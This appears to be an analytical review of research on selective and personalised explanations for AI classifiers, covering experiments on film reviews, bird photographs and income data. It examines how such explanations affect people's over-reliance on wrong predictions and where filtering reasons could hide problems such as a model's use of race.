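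The higher ratings may not be good news. These participants were more willing to use the AI, even though it had just been wrong about half of the reviews and they had not caught significantly more of its mistakes than the other participants.

### Two reviews with most of the mistakes

Lai and colleagues then looked at the error rate for each review and found that two of the 20 accounted for a large share of the mistakes. Selection reduced errors on those two reviews and increased them on others, especially in the group that had written down words. They concluded that the fixed set of reviews had biased the results and that the results might not generalise to other reviews.

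Recruiting more people for a fixed set of reviews gives a better estimate of how people handle those reviews, but no information about how they handle others. The measure of over-reliance also used only ten wrong predictions, so each one made up a tenth of it.

However, selection did help on the two difficult reviews, so they cannot explain why it failed to help overall. Without them, the selective explanations would have looked worse relative to the originals. The extra errors on the remaining reviews still need explaining.

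On some reviews, people who had written down words made more mistakes, which Lai and colleagues blame on the poor quality of the written input. Their main example is the Deanna Durbin review. For one of these participants, the belief prediction model had left "this" and "to" highlighted in red, while the model for a participant in the critique group had greyed them out. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and it rests on a handful of reviews. It also doesn't explain why the critique group, whose input was better, did not significantly outperform the control group.

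### Panel input on random and fixed reviews

The second experiment had 161 participants, recruited in the same way and split into four groups of about 40, who gave no input. Two groups judged the 20 fixed reviews from the first experiment. The other two judged reviews drawn at random, again with half of the predictions wrong. In each pair, one group saw the original highlights and the other saw highlights selected using the panel's judgments.

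Random draws cover many more of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier is 85.2% accurate, so it gets 74 of the 500 test reviews wrong, compared with ten in the fixed set.

On the random reviews, selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. Overall agreement with the classifier fell from 69.0% to 63.3%. Lai and colleagues report that all three changes were significant. On the fixed reviews, none of these measures changed significantly, and performance tended to be slightly worse with selection, as in the first experiment.

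| Outcome, compared with original highlights | Self-input, fixed reviews | Panel input, fixed reviews | Panel input, random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant change | No significant change | Higher |
| Over-reliance | No significant change | No significant change | Lower |
| Time taken | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Mental demand | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
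| Perceived usefulness | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Perceived understanding | Higher (borderline for written input) | Higher | Higher |

Lai and colleagues infer from this pattern that the higher usefulness ratings in the first experiment came from giving input and feeling in control of the AI, and that any gain in speed came from practice. That seems likely, but the self-input groups also saw selections based on their own judgments, which they may have found more useful than selections based on a panel's. Neither experiment included a group that gave input and then saw the original highlights, which would have helped separate these explanations.

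Perceived understanding, measured by a single survey question about how well people felt they understood the AI's predictions, was the only measure that improved in all three comparisons. Nobody tested whether people understood the classifier better, for example by asking them to guess its prediction on a new review. On the fixed reviews, people felt they understood more but did not catch more errors, so perceived understanding is a poor substitute for measuring error detection.

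### How many errors people caught

Lai and colleagues report over-reliance and overall agreement, but not how often people accepted correct predictions. That figure can be worked out. Half of the predictions were right and half were wrong, so overall agreement is the average of the two acceptance rates:

agreement with correct predictions = 2 × overall agreement − over-reliance.

This gives 2 × 69.0 − 44.4 = 93.6% for the original highlights and 2 × 63.3 − 31.5 = 95.1% for the selected ones.

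| Random reviews | Original highlights | Selected highlights | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted (reported) | 44.4% | 31.5% | −12.9 |
| Errors caught (derived) | 55.6% | 68.5% | +12.9 |
| Correct predictions accepted (derived) | 93.6% | 95.1% | +1.5 |
| Accuracy (reported) | 74.6% | 81.8% | +7.2 |

The derived figures agree with the reported accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. People caught between five and six of every ten wrong predictions with the original highlights and almost seven with the selected ones.

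Over-reliance fell without participants rejecting more of the correct predictions, so they became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations are supposed to achieve this but seldom do. A fall in over-reliance alone would not have shown it, because anything that makes people suspicious of an AI will lead them to reject more of its mistakes, and usually more of its correct predictions too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by contrast, the effect of written explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

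The positive result from Lai and colleagues rests on one comparison between two groups, about 80 people in total. They tested many outcomes on two sets of reviews and reported no correction for the number of tests. The effect is large enough to take seriously, but a single significant comparison is not enough to establish its size.

### What would happen if errors were rarer

In ordinary use, the classifier would be right about 85.2% of reviews and not 50%. If people caught errors and accepted correct predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would be:

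- with the original highlights, 0.852 × 93.6% + 0.148 × 55.6% ≈ 88.0%
- with the selected highlights, 0.852 × 95.1% + 0.148 × 68.5% ≈ 91.2%

Out of 1,000 reviews, selection would help people catch about 19 more of the 148 errors and wrongly overrule about 13 fewer correct predictions. Accuracy would rise by 3.2 percentage points, less than half the gain in the experiment. This gain would also depend much more on the 1.5-point difference in agreement with correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. Without that difference, the gain would be about 1.9 points.

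The rates might also change with the AI's accuracy. People who notice that an AI is wrong half the time have good reason to check its work, but if it is wrong about one time in seven, they will see long runs of correct predictions and may stop paying attention to the highlights, filtered or not. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found that participants who trusted the AI less tended to perform better, and noted that this might be because half of the AI's answers in their experiment were wrong. With a more accurate AI, the same distrust would hurt people's performance more than it helped.

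Suspicion does much more harm when errors are rare, because people have more correct predictions to reject by mistake. At 85.2% accuracy, there are almost six correct predictions for every wrong one. If selection made people just suspicious enough to accept about two percentage points fewer of the correct predictions, they would lose nearly all the benefit of catching 12.9 points more of the errors. The experiment showed no sign of such a drop, but it wasn't designed to detect one that small.

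Experiments in which people expect the AI to be right most of the time give some reason for caution, though they used written explanations and did not select reasons for the user. The AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was right about three-quarters of the time. Explanations increased the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, even though people did not override more of the bad advice. Because most of the advice was good, they could improve their score just by accepting more of it.

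In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. When its prediction was wrong, 33.67% of participants' answers were correct after they saw the prediction, and that share didn't change after they read the explanation. When the prediction was right, the explanation slightly reduced the share of correct answers, from 64.81% to 62.04%. There was no evidence that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong.

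### Whether a panel is better than the user's own input

The experiments don't show that a panel's judgments work better than a user's own. The fixed reviews were the only ones on which both self-input and panel input were tested, and neither produced a significant gain there. Panel input did better on the random reviews, but no one tried self-input on those, so it's unclear whether it would have worked as well.

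There is also no obvious reason to discount the fixed reviews, since the researchers drew them at random with the same balance of sentiment and correctness. If selection helps on average but one random draw of 20 reviews shows no benefit, the effect probably varies a lot between reviews. An organisation could not then assume that the average benefit would hold for its own documents. Alternatively, the gain on the random reviews may have been partly luck. The results cannot rule this out, because a significant difference on one set and a non-significant one on the other do not show that the effect differs between the sets, and Lai and colleagues report no direct test of whether it does.

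A panel may do well because a majority vote among about 40 people removes many careless or eccentric answers, so the belief prediction model learns from cleaner labels. When judging film reviews, most people agree about which words matter, so a person's own labels may add more noise than useful information about that person. This is a conjecture, and it would be less convincing in a task where people reason in different ways.

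To test whether tailoring itself matters, researchers could give some participants a selection learned from their own judgments and others a selection learned from another person's, with the same number of labels and the same reviews. If people did equally well with a stranger's selection, there would be no point in asking every user for input. Comparing an individual's selection with one from a panel of 40 doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the panel's labels are also more reliable.

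### Missing comparison groups

Every control group in the two experiments saw the original LIME highlights, and none saw the classifier's prediction alone. Ordinary highlights had made people accept more wrong predictions in one of Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, and the original highlights may have had the same effect here. If so, selection partly reversed that effect, and participants might have done just as well without highlights.

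Later studies show how much the choice of baseline matters. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutral written explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The study would not have detected this increase if it had compared only different kinds of explanation.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) added a comparison with people who worked without AI. Tutors and people recruited through Prolific made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, those who worked without it made significantly fewer mistakes than those who saw its suggestions, whether as a bare label, highlighted text or written reasoning. With labels or highlights, the Prolific participants were also significantly more likely than the tutors to follow the AI's wrong suggestions. Lai and colleagues recruited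 only through Prolific, so people trained in a task might respond differently to selective explanations.

The remaining 31.5% also includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI, because Lai and colleagues collected only one answer per review, after participants had seen the prediction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such mistakes by counting over-reliance only when someone switches from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one.

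Both groups might even have done better without help. Unaided people got about 84% of the beer and book reviews right in Bansal and colleagues' study, while the participants who saw selective highlights got 81.8% of the film reviews right. These figures come from different tasks, and reviews that fool the classifier may also be harder for people. But the AI was wrong half the time, and improving its explanations does not show that it is worth consulting.

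The experiments also cannot separate relevance from brevity. Greying out words leaves fewer highlights, and people might catch more errors simply because they have less to look at. Testing a group that saw equally few highlights, chosen at random, would settle this, but no one has done so. Two results hint that brevity is not the whole explanation. On wrongly classified reviews, panel selection increased the share of highlighted words that supported the right verdict, which a random filter would not do on average. Panel selection also did not make people faster on the random reviews (p = 0.76), as one might expect if it had mainly saved them reading, though they could have used the saved time to read the review more closely.

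The study by Pafla and colleagues comes closest to such a test, since it compared human and machine highlights of similar length. Forty people answered questions about short passages and either highlighted the words that justified their answer or explained it in writing. The human highlights averaged 14.57 words. The researchers then used two standard methods to highlight words for a language model's answers, and kept only the 15 highest-scoring words from each. Without this limit, the machine highlights were scattered across the whole passage. They also overlapped with the human ones by only about 21%.

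A new group of 136 people judged whether answers were right. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers, with one kind of explanation or none. The researchers told participants that everything came from an AI, even when a person had written it, to keep them from favouring explanations because people wrote them.

Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, but how accurately they judged the answers did not differ significantly between conditions. Accuracy was highest with the machine highlights rated least helpful, and people who saw no explanation also did better than those who saw human highlights.

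This weakens the idea that highlights help people catch errors as long as they are short and look relevant. However, the human highlights are only loosely comparable to selective explanations, because they marked a person's reasons for an answer and were not selected from a model's reasons. When the answer was wrong, they marked the passage that had misled that person. They also always supported the answer shown, whereas filtering a classifier's reasons can leave words that count against its prediction. The study had as few as 15 people for each kind of explanation, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

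### Letting users steer the model

Users can also choose which parts of each input matter. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* with CHM-Corr++, a program that lets people choose which parts of a photograph a bird classifier uses.

The classifier first finds the 50 training photographs most similar to the new one. It then divides the new photograph into a grid of 49 patches, compares them with the matching patches in each of the 50 candidates, and predicts the species from the closest matches. Its explanation consists of five training photographs of the predicted species, with marks showing which patches correspond. Sometimes these patches contain only background, or parts of the bird that don't distinguish it from other species.

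Some participants saw only this fixed explanation. Others could also select patches, run the classifier again on those alone, and see the new prediction and explanation. They could repeat this as often as they liked, and did so 1.93 times per decision on average. Both groups had to accept or reject the classifier's original label.

In one example, the classifier mislabeled a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used patches that covered only the body. After the user selected patches that also included the beak, the classifier correctly predicted a cardinal, which gave the user a good reason to reject the first label.

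The participants were 18 people with expertise in machine learning, mostly graduate students. They made 1,400 decisions, in 70 batches of 20, about photographs from a set of 600. The classifier was right about half of the 600 photographs and wrong about the other half.

| Decisions that were correct | Fixed explanation | User could steer the model |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 72.68% | 73.57% |
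| Classifier originally right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Classifier originally wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference was far from significant (p = 0.749), and people who could steer the model caught slightly fewer errors than those who could not. Although the study was small, a rough calculation based on how much accuracy varied between batches puts the effect on the share of errors caught between a drop of nine percentage points and a gain of eight. A gain as large as the one Lai and colleagues found would therefore be surprising. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats the 70 batches as independent even though they came from only 18 people.

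The results after people intervened suggest why steering did not help. When the classifier's original label was wrong and stayed the same, participants correctly rejected it only 52.55% of the time. They rejected it 62.11% of the time when it changed to another wrong species, and 65.43% when it changed to the right one. A change of label therefore seems to have rightly made people suspicious of the original. But it also made them suspicious when the original label was right. Their accuracy was then 75.21%, compared with 90.80% when the label stayed the same.

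These figures do not prove that the changes caused the decisions. A classifier is more likely to change its prediction on difficult photographs, and people find many of the same photographs difficult.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement. The birds were mostly large and in the centre of the picture, so the classifier was usually using the right area already. Also, if the right species was not among the 50 candidates, no choice of patches could produce it. In one case, the classifier predicted four different sparrows as the user adjusted the patches, none of them correct. The researchers suggest that steering would be more useful with cluttered scenes and a better classifier.

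Steering a model can change its prediction and the reasons behind it, while filtering an explanation changes neither. In CHM-Corr++, the user chooses which parts of the picture the classifier uses, and the classifier can then produce a new prediction and explanation. This avoids hiding anything that influenced the new prediction, but it makes the user's task harder, because they have to judge whether the first label was right from what the classifier would have predicted using a different part of the picture.

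Steering also requires the user to make new choices for every photograph, whereas a filter learns from judgments that the user or a panel has already given and adds no work afterwards. The steering choices help only if the user already has some idea of which features distinguish the species. For these reasons, the result for birds is at most weak evidence against selecting explanations by relevance. It does show that giving people control over which features matter, even case by case, is not enough to make them better at catching errors.

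### Later tests of personalised explanations

A limited search, mostly of preprints, found no replication of either of Lai and colleagues' experiments. It also found no 2025 or 2026 study that selected a model's reasons for individual users and then measured separately how those users handled right and wrong predictions. Such studies may exist, but the positive result from 2023 still appears to be the only one, and it comes from one small classifier and one kind of text.

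Recent studies tend not to test whether explanations adapted to people help them catch mistakes. The 2026 studies of written explanations separate right advice from wrong but give everyone the same kind of explanation. Studies that do adapt explanations usually ask people which ones they like or understand. The evaluation in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, for instance, used a questionnaire and asked participants to pick the explanation they understood better, neither of which would show whether they had become better at noticing mistakes.

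Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, measured decisions in an experiment with 240 people. Participants ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. They were more likely to move towards the AI's ranking when it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. The researchers deliberately chose stocks that were about equally good, so there was no wrong advice to catch, and changing a ranking was neither an improvement nor a mistake.

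The closest design, in *Adjust for Trust*, adapts the timing of explanations to the user but does not select the reasons that the user considers relevant. The AI gives reasons for its recommendation when the user's trust in it is low. The researchers expected this to stop people from rejecting good advice without an equal rise in over-reliance, and measured rejection of good advice and over-reliance separately.

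## Why removing irrelevant features can reveal an error, and when it conceals one

Greying out words gives readers less information about the classifier, so it isn't obvious why it would help them catch its mistakes. Lai and colleagues suggest that many of the irrelevant words are ones the classifier was wrong to use, and that the evidence for the right answer stands out more without them. This argument needs four things to be true:

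1. The highlighted words are the ones that drove the classifier's prediction.
2. When the classifier is wrong, it has relied unusually heavily on words that people would reject.
3. People's judgments of relevance are a good guide to which words indicate the right answer.
4. Readers notice that the remaining words support the prediction weakly or contradict it, and they act on this.

LIME only approximates the classifier, so it can wrongly give a word a large weight. Greying out that word makes the explanation tidier but doesn't show whether the classifier made a mistake.

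### The balance of the highlights

Lai and colleagues checked whether selection changed the share of highlighted words that supported the correct label. The shares below are for the randomly drawn reviews, with the panel's judgments.

| Highlighted words that supported the correct label | Original highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Classifier right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

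Selection improved the balance by 7.6 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and by 1.5 points when it was right. This difference is the main evidence that wrong predictions rely on words people would reject, but it reflects which way the removed words pushed the prediction, not how many were removed.

We can roughly estimate what the filter removed by assuming it greyed out half of the highlighted words in both cases. The original share of words supporting the correct label is then the average of the shares among the kept and removed words. For wrong predictions, 28.3% of the removed words would have supported the correct label, because (43.5 + 28.3) / 2 = 35.9, and the other 71.7% would have supported the classifier's mistake. For correct predictions, the same calculation gives 76.2% of removed words supporting the classifier.

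The removed words therefore supported the classifier's prediction about equally often whether it was right or wrong (76.2% and 71.7%). The words that stayed coloured supported it 79.2% of the time when it was right and 56.5% when it was wrong, so they are a much better guide to whether the classifier made a mistake. The results are similar if we assume that the filter removed a third or two-thirds of the words. If this is right, selection can help even when the classifier doesn't rely more on irrelevant words in its errors, because irrelevant words tend to support whatever it predicted.

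Even after selection, most coloured words on wrongly classified reviews favoured the wrong answer. Someone who just counted red and blue words would usually still agree with the classifier, although the majority may have changed in some reviews. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the content of the review and the highlighted words may matter more than the balance of colours. The balance also improved on the fixed reviews, but over-reliance did not fall significantly there, so a better balance is not enough by itself to reduce over-reliance.

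### Why the reader's own knowledge matters

Lai and colleagues connect their explanation to a theory by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, two of whom also worked on the film-review experiments. The theory separates the correct answer for an input *x*, written *f*(*x*), from the model's prediction, *g*(*x*). The model makes an error when the two differ:

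*z*(*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.

Methods like LIME compute an explanation from the classifier *g* alone. If the correct label of a review changed from positive to negative while the text and the classifier stayed the same, LIME would produce the same highlights. Someone who knows nothing about the task therefore can't tell from the highlights whether the prediction is right.

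Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that an explanation can help people guess the model's prediction when they can't see it. Once they can see the prediction, an explanation computed from the model alone can't help them judge whether the prediction is correct, unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The alien can learn from a highlight on "basketball" that the model associates this string of symbols with sport. But the alien can't tell whether the association makes sense, so it has no better option than to follow the model.

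People can bring two kinds of knowledge to a model's explanation. One is relevance, such as knowing that race should not be used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The other is how a feature should affect the prediction, which Chen, Feng and colleagues call mechanism. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely would distrust a model that predicts a higher risk for defendants with a degree. Lai and colleagues' filter uses only relevance, so it would keep "education" in the explanation and leave the user to notice that the model has the effect backwards.

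The theory doesn't fit film reviews well. It assumes that people make full use of the information they have. Under that assumption, someone who could perfectly judge a review's sentiment would need no explanation to spot an error. Lai and colleagues' participants could presumably understand most of the reviews, yet they accepted many of the wrong predictions. Some of these mistakes probably came from inattention, which the theory doesn't cover. Selection may have helped by reminding people of what they already knew.

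Panel input could do more than this, because the proof covers only explanations computed from the model alone, and a panel's judgments add knowledge of the task. Even the alien could learn from grey words that people reject much of what the model used. A user's own judgments can't add to what that user knows about the task. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether selection would expose errors if the people providing the judgments knew little about the task.

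Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and level of education to decide whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers invented the model's predictions and explanations. For 106 participants, they renamed the features "feature A" and "feature B" so that people could not apply what they knew about income. This group agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for people who saw the real names.

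Seventy people in the second group believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the model 90.71% of the time when it made the prediction they would expect and highlighted education, and 83.57% of the time when it made the same prediction but highlighted age. In the second case, the model might predict a high income for someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree and give the person's age as the reason. That reason made no sense given the participants' beliefs, but it lowered agreement by only seven points.

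Agreement fell to between 22% and 25% when the prediction itself was unexpected. People could have rejected those predictions without looking at the explanation, so the seven-point difference is a better measure of the explanation's effect. The experiment measured only agreement, not whether people caught errors.

### Whether people act on a bad reason

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI's predictions. Half predicted incomes from census data, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's help, seeing one kind of explanation for eight cases and another kind for the other eight. The AI was right about ten of the 16.

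One kind of explanation showed LIME's weights, as bars for the income data and as coloured words for the biographies. The other showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, along with the AI's predictions for them and the correct answers.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Alone | With LIME weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
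| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people did worse with LIME weights than they had alone. The difference was significant for the biographies (p < 0.01) but not for incomes (p = 0.09). Showing people similar cases had no such effect.

Participants overrode the AI because they had a strong view of the answer themselves, disagreed with something in the explanation, or saw signs that the prediction was unreliable. The argument for selective explanations depends mostly on people disagreeing with the explanation.

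Seeing an explanation often didn't stop participants from following a wrong prediction. The recordings include 17 biography decisions in which participants were right on their own and then saw a wrong prediction with highlighted words. They switched to the AI's answer in ten of them. In three of those ten, they said they had only a weak opinion about the answer, and in another three they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

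Some explanations also had nearly equal weight on each side, which can mean that the model is close to changing its prediction. Participants noticed this only twice among the cases where the AI was wrong and they had first been right. When the classifier is wrong, selection brings the coloured words closer to an even balance, so it may produce a warning that few people will notice.

Objections to an explanation could also be harmful. In six decisions across the two tasks, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing LIME weights, even though the AI was also right, mainly because they disagreed with a detail such as a feature's exact weight. Removing details that don't matter might prevent some of these mistakes. One participant also complained that coloured words made them "think less", even when the words were uninformative, which is another reason to highlight fewer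 of them.

The similar cases fit Chen, Feng and colleagues' theory well because they came with the correct answers, which LIME never uses. If the AI had been wrong about both cases, participants had evidence against its prediction even if they couldn't judge which features mattered. Even so, eleven participants preferred LIME weights, including seven who had made better decisions with similar cases.

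The sample was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud probably made them more attentive than usual, which makes it more worrying that they followed an AI whose reasons they had just criticised. None of them saw a selective explanation, so the study can't show whether greying out a meaningless word would have made them take their objection more seriously or forget it.

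### Four kinds of feature and three hard cases

Each input feature falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model used it and whether the user considers it relevant. The examples come from the invented review in which the writer forgot their popcorn.

| | Relevant to the user | Irrelevant to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model used it | Stays coloured ("wonderful") | Turns grey ("this") |
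| Model made little use of it | Never highlighted ("tense") | Never highlighted ("popcorn") |

Showing only the features a user considers relevant is most likely to expose an error when the model relied on irrelevant features and the relevant ones count against its answer. It can mislead when the user misjudges whether a feature is relevant, or when the remaining features support the wrong answer.

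A model may be right for a reason that the user doesn't know. In a classifier trained to detect fake hotel reviews, "Chicago" was an important sign of a fake, though most people would call the word irrelevant. People who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood, but they could still name the city, and the fake reviews in this dataset were about hotels in Chicago.

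A relevance filter would grey out "Chicago". Users might then reject a correct prediction because the rest of the explanation looked weak, and they would be less likely to learn something true about fake reviews. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes earlier work on image classification in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations were implausible.

Chen, Feng and colleagues use "Chicago" both as a word that people rightly reject and as one that could teach them something. Both can be true, because the clue may work on this dataset and fail on reviews of hotels elsewhere. The researchers suggest telling users how often the model is right when it relies on a given feature. If the model were right 90% of the time when "Chicago" was important, users would have a reason to take the word seriously, at least for similar reviews. Calculating this figure requires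 the correct answers, so it gives users information that the highlights can't.

A model may also be wrong because of words that look relevant, such as "hated" and "dull" in the popcorn review. Filtering out the other words can then make the mistake look more reasonable.

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) found a small effect of this kind with photographs. The 163 participants saw 24 photographs that a classifier had mislabelled and, as an attention check, eight it had labelled correctly. Each came with a similar photograph from the training data. For half of the mislabelled photographs, boxes also marked the part that had most influenced the classifier and the matching part of the training photograph. Participants rated how correct each label was from 1 to 5.

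Most of the wrong labels got low ratings with or without a box. A few were ambiguous, such as "lemon" for a pot pie decorated with lemons. In one of the two sets of photographs, the box raised the average rating of the ambiguous labels from 2.83 to 3.04.

This is weak evidence, because the researchers separated out the ambiguous photographs only after seeing the ratings, and the result was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), which looks for a change in one direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, p would be about 0.07. They also argue that the higher ratings were reasonable because the picture did contain lemons. But a box around the lemons would not help someone who needed to know what the dish was. The box marked the part that mattered most to the classifier, without using anyone's judgment of relevance, so the study shows only that highlighting a recognisable part can make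 a mistake look more reasonable.

Kenny and colleagues describe a zebra that the classifier labelled "fence" because of the blue background and the grass. Marking those areas makes the mistake easier to see. A relevance filter would probably play them down, and to spot the mistake the user would have to notice that little evidence for a fence was left.

The hardest case is a model that relies on a feature the user would forbid. Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's race. When a developer asks loan officers which features matter for assessing risk, they leave race out because using it would be wrong. The filter then plays race down as if it were irrelevant, although the officers would want to see it more than any other part of the explanation. If the display hides the features they left out, they might never learn that the model uses race, even if nobody meant to conceal it.

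Race also differs from "this" and "to" because using it is unacceptable even though it might make the model's predictions more accurate on past data. The officer's objection therefore doesn't depend on the prediction being wrong, and a filter that improves error detection would not necessarily help. Zip codes make the problem worse, because an officer may consider them relevant to property values while the model uses them as a stand-in for race. The filter would then leave the zip code in the explanation, where it would look legitimate.

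Also asking which features the model must not use would solve part of the problem, because the interface could then always show those features, whatever the relevance filter predicted. It would still miss proxies for them that nobody had thought to list.

### The dispute over faithfulness

Critics can object that a selective explanation misrepresents the model because it leaves out reasons that people dislike. A bad model has more such reasons, so leaving them out improves its explanations the most. *Processing, Priming, Probing*, a framework for involving people in the design of explanations, warns more generally that putting people's needs first often makes explanations less accurate about the model.

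Lai and colleagues accept that selection and faithfulness are in tension, but reply that selection is meant to help people process information without being overwhelmed, that people should control what they see, and that a display can preserve the original explanation. Greying out words preserves part of it. They also cite researchers who argue that an explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. LIME's highlights are already an approximation cut down to ten words, so both the original and the selective explanation are incomplete.

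These replies are reasonable, but they are somewhat in tension. If selection works because people ignore the grey words, then the information is on the screen but has little influence on their decisions. But people have to look at the grey words if selection works by showing how much of the model's reasoning was irrelevant. Lai and colleagues mention both possibilities, describing how removing words improves the balance of the remaining highlights and suggesting that the grey words may contrast with the user's own reasons.

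Comparing greyed-out words with hidden ones would help to settle this, but Lai and colleagues tested only the grey display. If people caught more errors with grey words, the contrast would matter, and hiding words would reduce accuracy as well as faithfulness. If they did equally well with both displays, the grey words would probably contribute little to error detection.

An incomplete explanation is less dangerous when users can check it against the input. Someone judging a film review can read the whole text and discover that "dull" describes the writer's expectations rather than the film. But if a loan model's explanation shows only three reasons, users may have no way to discover a fourth that was left out. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations for an AI fact-checker that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported its verdict. People who saw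 these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw none. The researchers think the focus on evidence may have made flaws easier to spot, but warn that evidence picked selectively or taken out of context could be very persuasive.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the explanation is for. A filter that hides "this" and "to" does little harm to someone choosing a film, who has the review in front of them. Engineers trying to find out what is wrong with the classifier need to see those words.

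### Highlighting the odd reasons instead

If irrelevant words are a sign of trouble, an interface could draw attention to them by selecting for abnormality, which Lai and colleagues recommend for debugging. They suggest collecting judgments of abnormality on cases where the model was wrong and, if only a few features are abnormal, marking them so that the rest of the explanation stays intact.

This handles the forbidden feature much better, since race would stand out wherever the model used it. It doesn't help with "hated" and "dull", which look normal. It also makes the "Chicago" problem worse, unless the user already has grounds to trust the model and wants to learn from it, because it presents a good but unfamiliar clue as a reason for suspicion.

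False alarms are the main problem for someone making everyday decisions. Suppose, as an invented example, that odd words appeared in 90% of the explanations for wrong predictions and 60% of those for correct ones. The film-review classifier is right 85.2% of the time, so out of 1,000 reviews the interface would flag about 133 wrong predictions and 511 correct ones. Almost four in five flags would be false alarms. Because correct predictions are so much more common, odd words would have to appear in far fewer of their explanations for the flags to be useful. Participants in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study sometimes abandoned correct answers over small disagreements with the explanation, and highlighting the oddest features would give people more to disagree with.

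Engineers can tolerate more false alarms because they look for patterns in the model's behaviour and don't have to accept or reject each prediction. An odd word that appears in hundreds of explanations is worth investigating even if most of the predictions being explained were correct.

### Showing human and model reasons together

A third approach shows the user's reasons alongside the model's. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, developed a way to compare the two across a large set of cases. Let *G* be the features a person marked as important and *S* the features that an explanation method found important to the model. They calculate three numbers:

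- the share of the human features that the model used, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|
- the share of the model's features that the person also marked, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|
- the overlap relative to all the features in either set, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G* ∪ *S*|

In the popcorn review, suppose a person marks "wonderful", "hated", "dull" and "tense" as relevant. LIME highlighted ten words, including the first three of these. The model therefore used three of the person's four words (75%), but only three of its ten words were ones the person had marked (30%). The overlap is three of the 11 words chosen by either (27%). The 30% figure is a warning about the classifier. If the interface hid the seven rejected words and someone calculated that figure from the remaining three, it would be 100%, as it would for any other classifier.

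However, a model can be right even when overlap is low. Boggust and colleagues show a photograph of a locomotive that an image classifier labelled correctly by relying on the tracks around it. In another photograph, the classifier used snow as evidence for an arctic fox and was wrong. Errors can also occur when overlap is high, as when the classifier relied on the right part of a picture of a snowplough but labelled it a pickup truck. These examples don't show how common each pattern is, but they confirm that both exceptions occur outside invented reviews.

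Showing both sets of reasons would reveal "tense" and keep "this" and "to" visible. Lai and colleagues suggest that this might reduce over-reliance further, but they did not test it.

The user would have more to look at, which is the problem selection was meant to solve. The interface would also need a source for the human reasons. Boggust and colleagues used existing annotations, such as boxes drawn around the object named by the correct label. A new case whose answer is still unknown has no such annotations, so an interface for everyday decisions would have to predict the user's reasons with something like a belief prediction model. Boggust and colleagues tried their method with a dermatologist and a machine-learning researcher who were examining a model's behaviour over many cases and could spend longer on an explanation than someone deciding whether to accept a single prediction.

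## Choosing explanations by their predicted effect on the user's decision

A decision model predicts what a person will decide after seeing a given explanation. A designer can use it to test every available explanation and show the user the one with the best predicted result. Lai and colleagues' belief prediction model estimates which words a user would consider relevant, but it doesn't predict whether the user will accept the classifier's label after seeing them.

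The designer must still choose which outcome to maximise. Some systems maximise success, the chance that the user decides correctly, while others maximise agreement, the chance that the user does what the AI suggests. The systems described here pick from ready-made explanations, but a decision model can also guide changes to the feature scores.

### Success and agreement

Let *c* be everything known about the case and the user, *x* an explanation, *d* the user's decision, *y* the correct answer and *a* the AI's answer. Maximising success means choosing the *x* with the highest P(*d* = *y* | *c*, *x*). Maximising agreement means choosing the *x* with the highest P(*d* = *a* | *c*, *x*). The two goals are the same when the AI is right. When it is wrong and there are only two possible answers, the user is correct exactly when they disagree with it, so the explanation most likely to produce agreement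 is the least likely to produce a correct decision.

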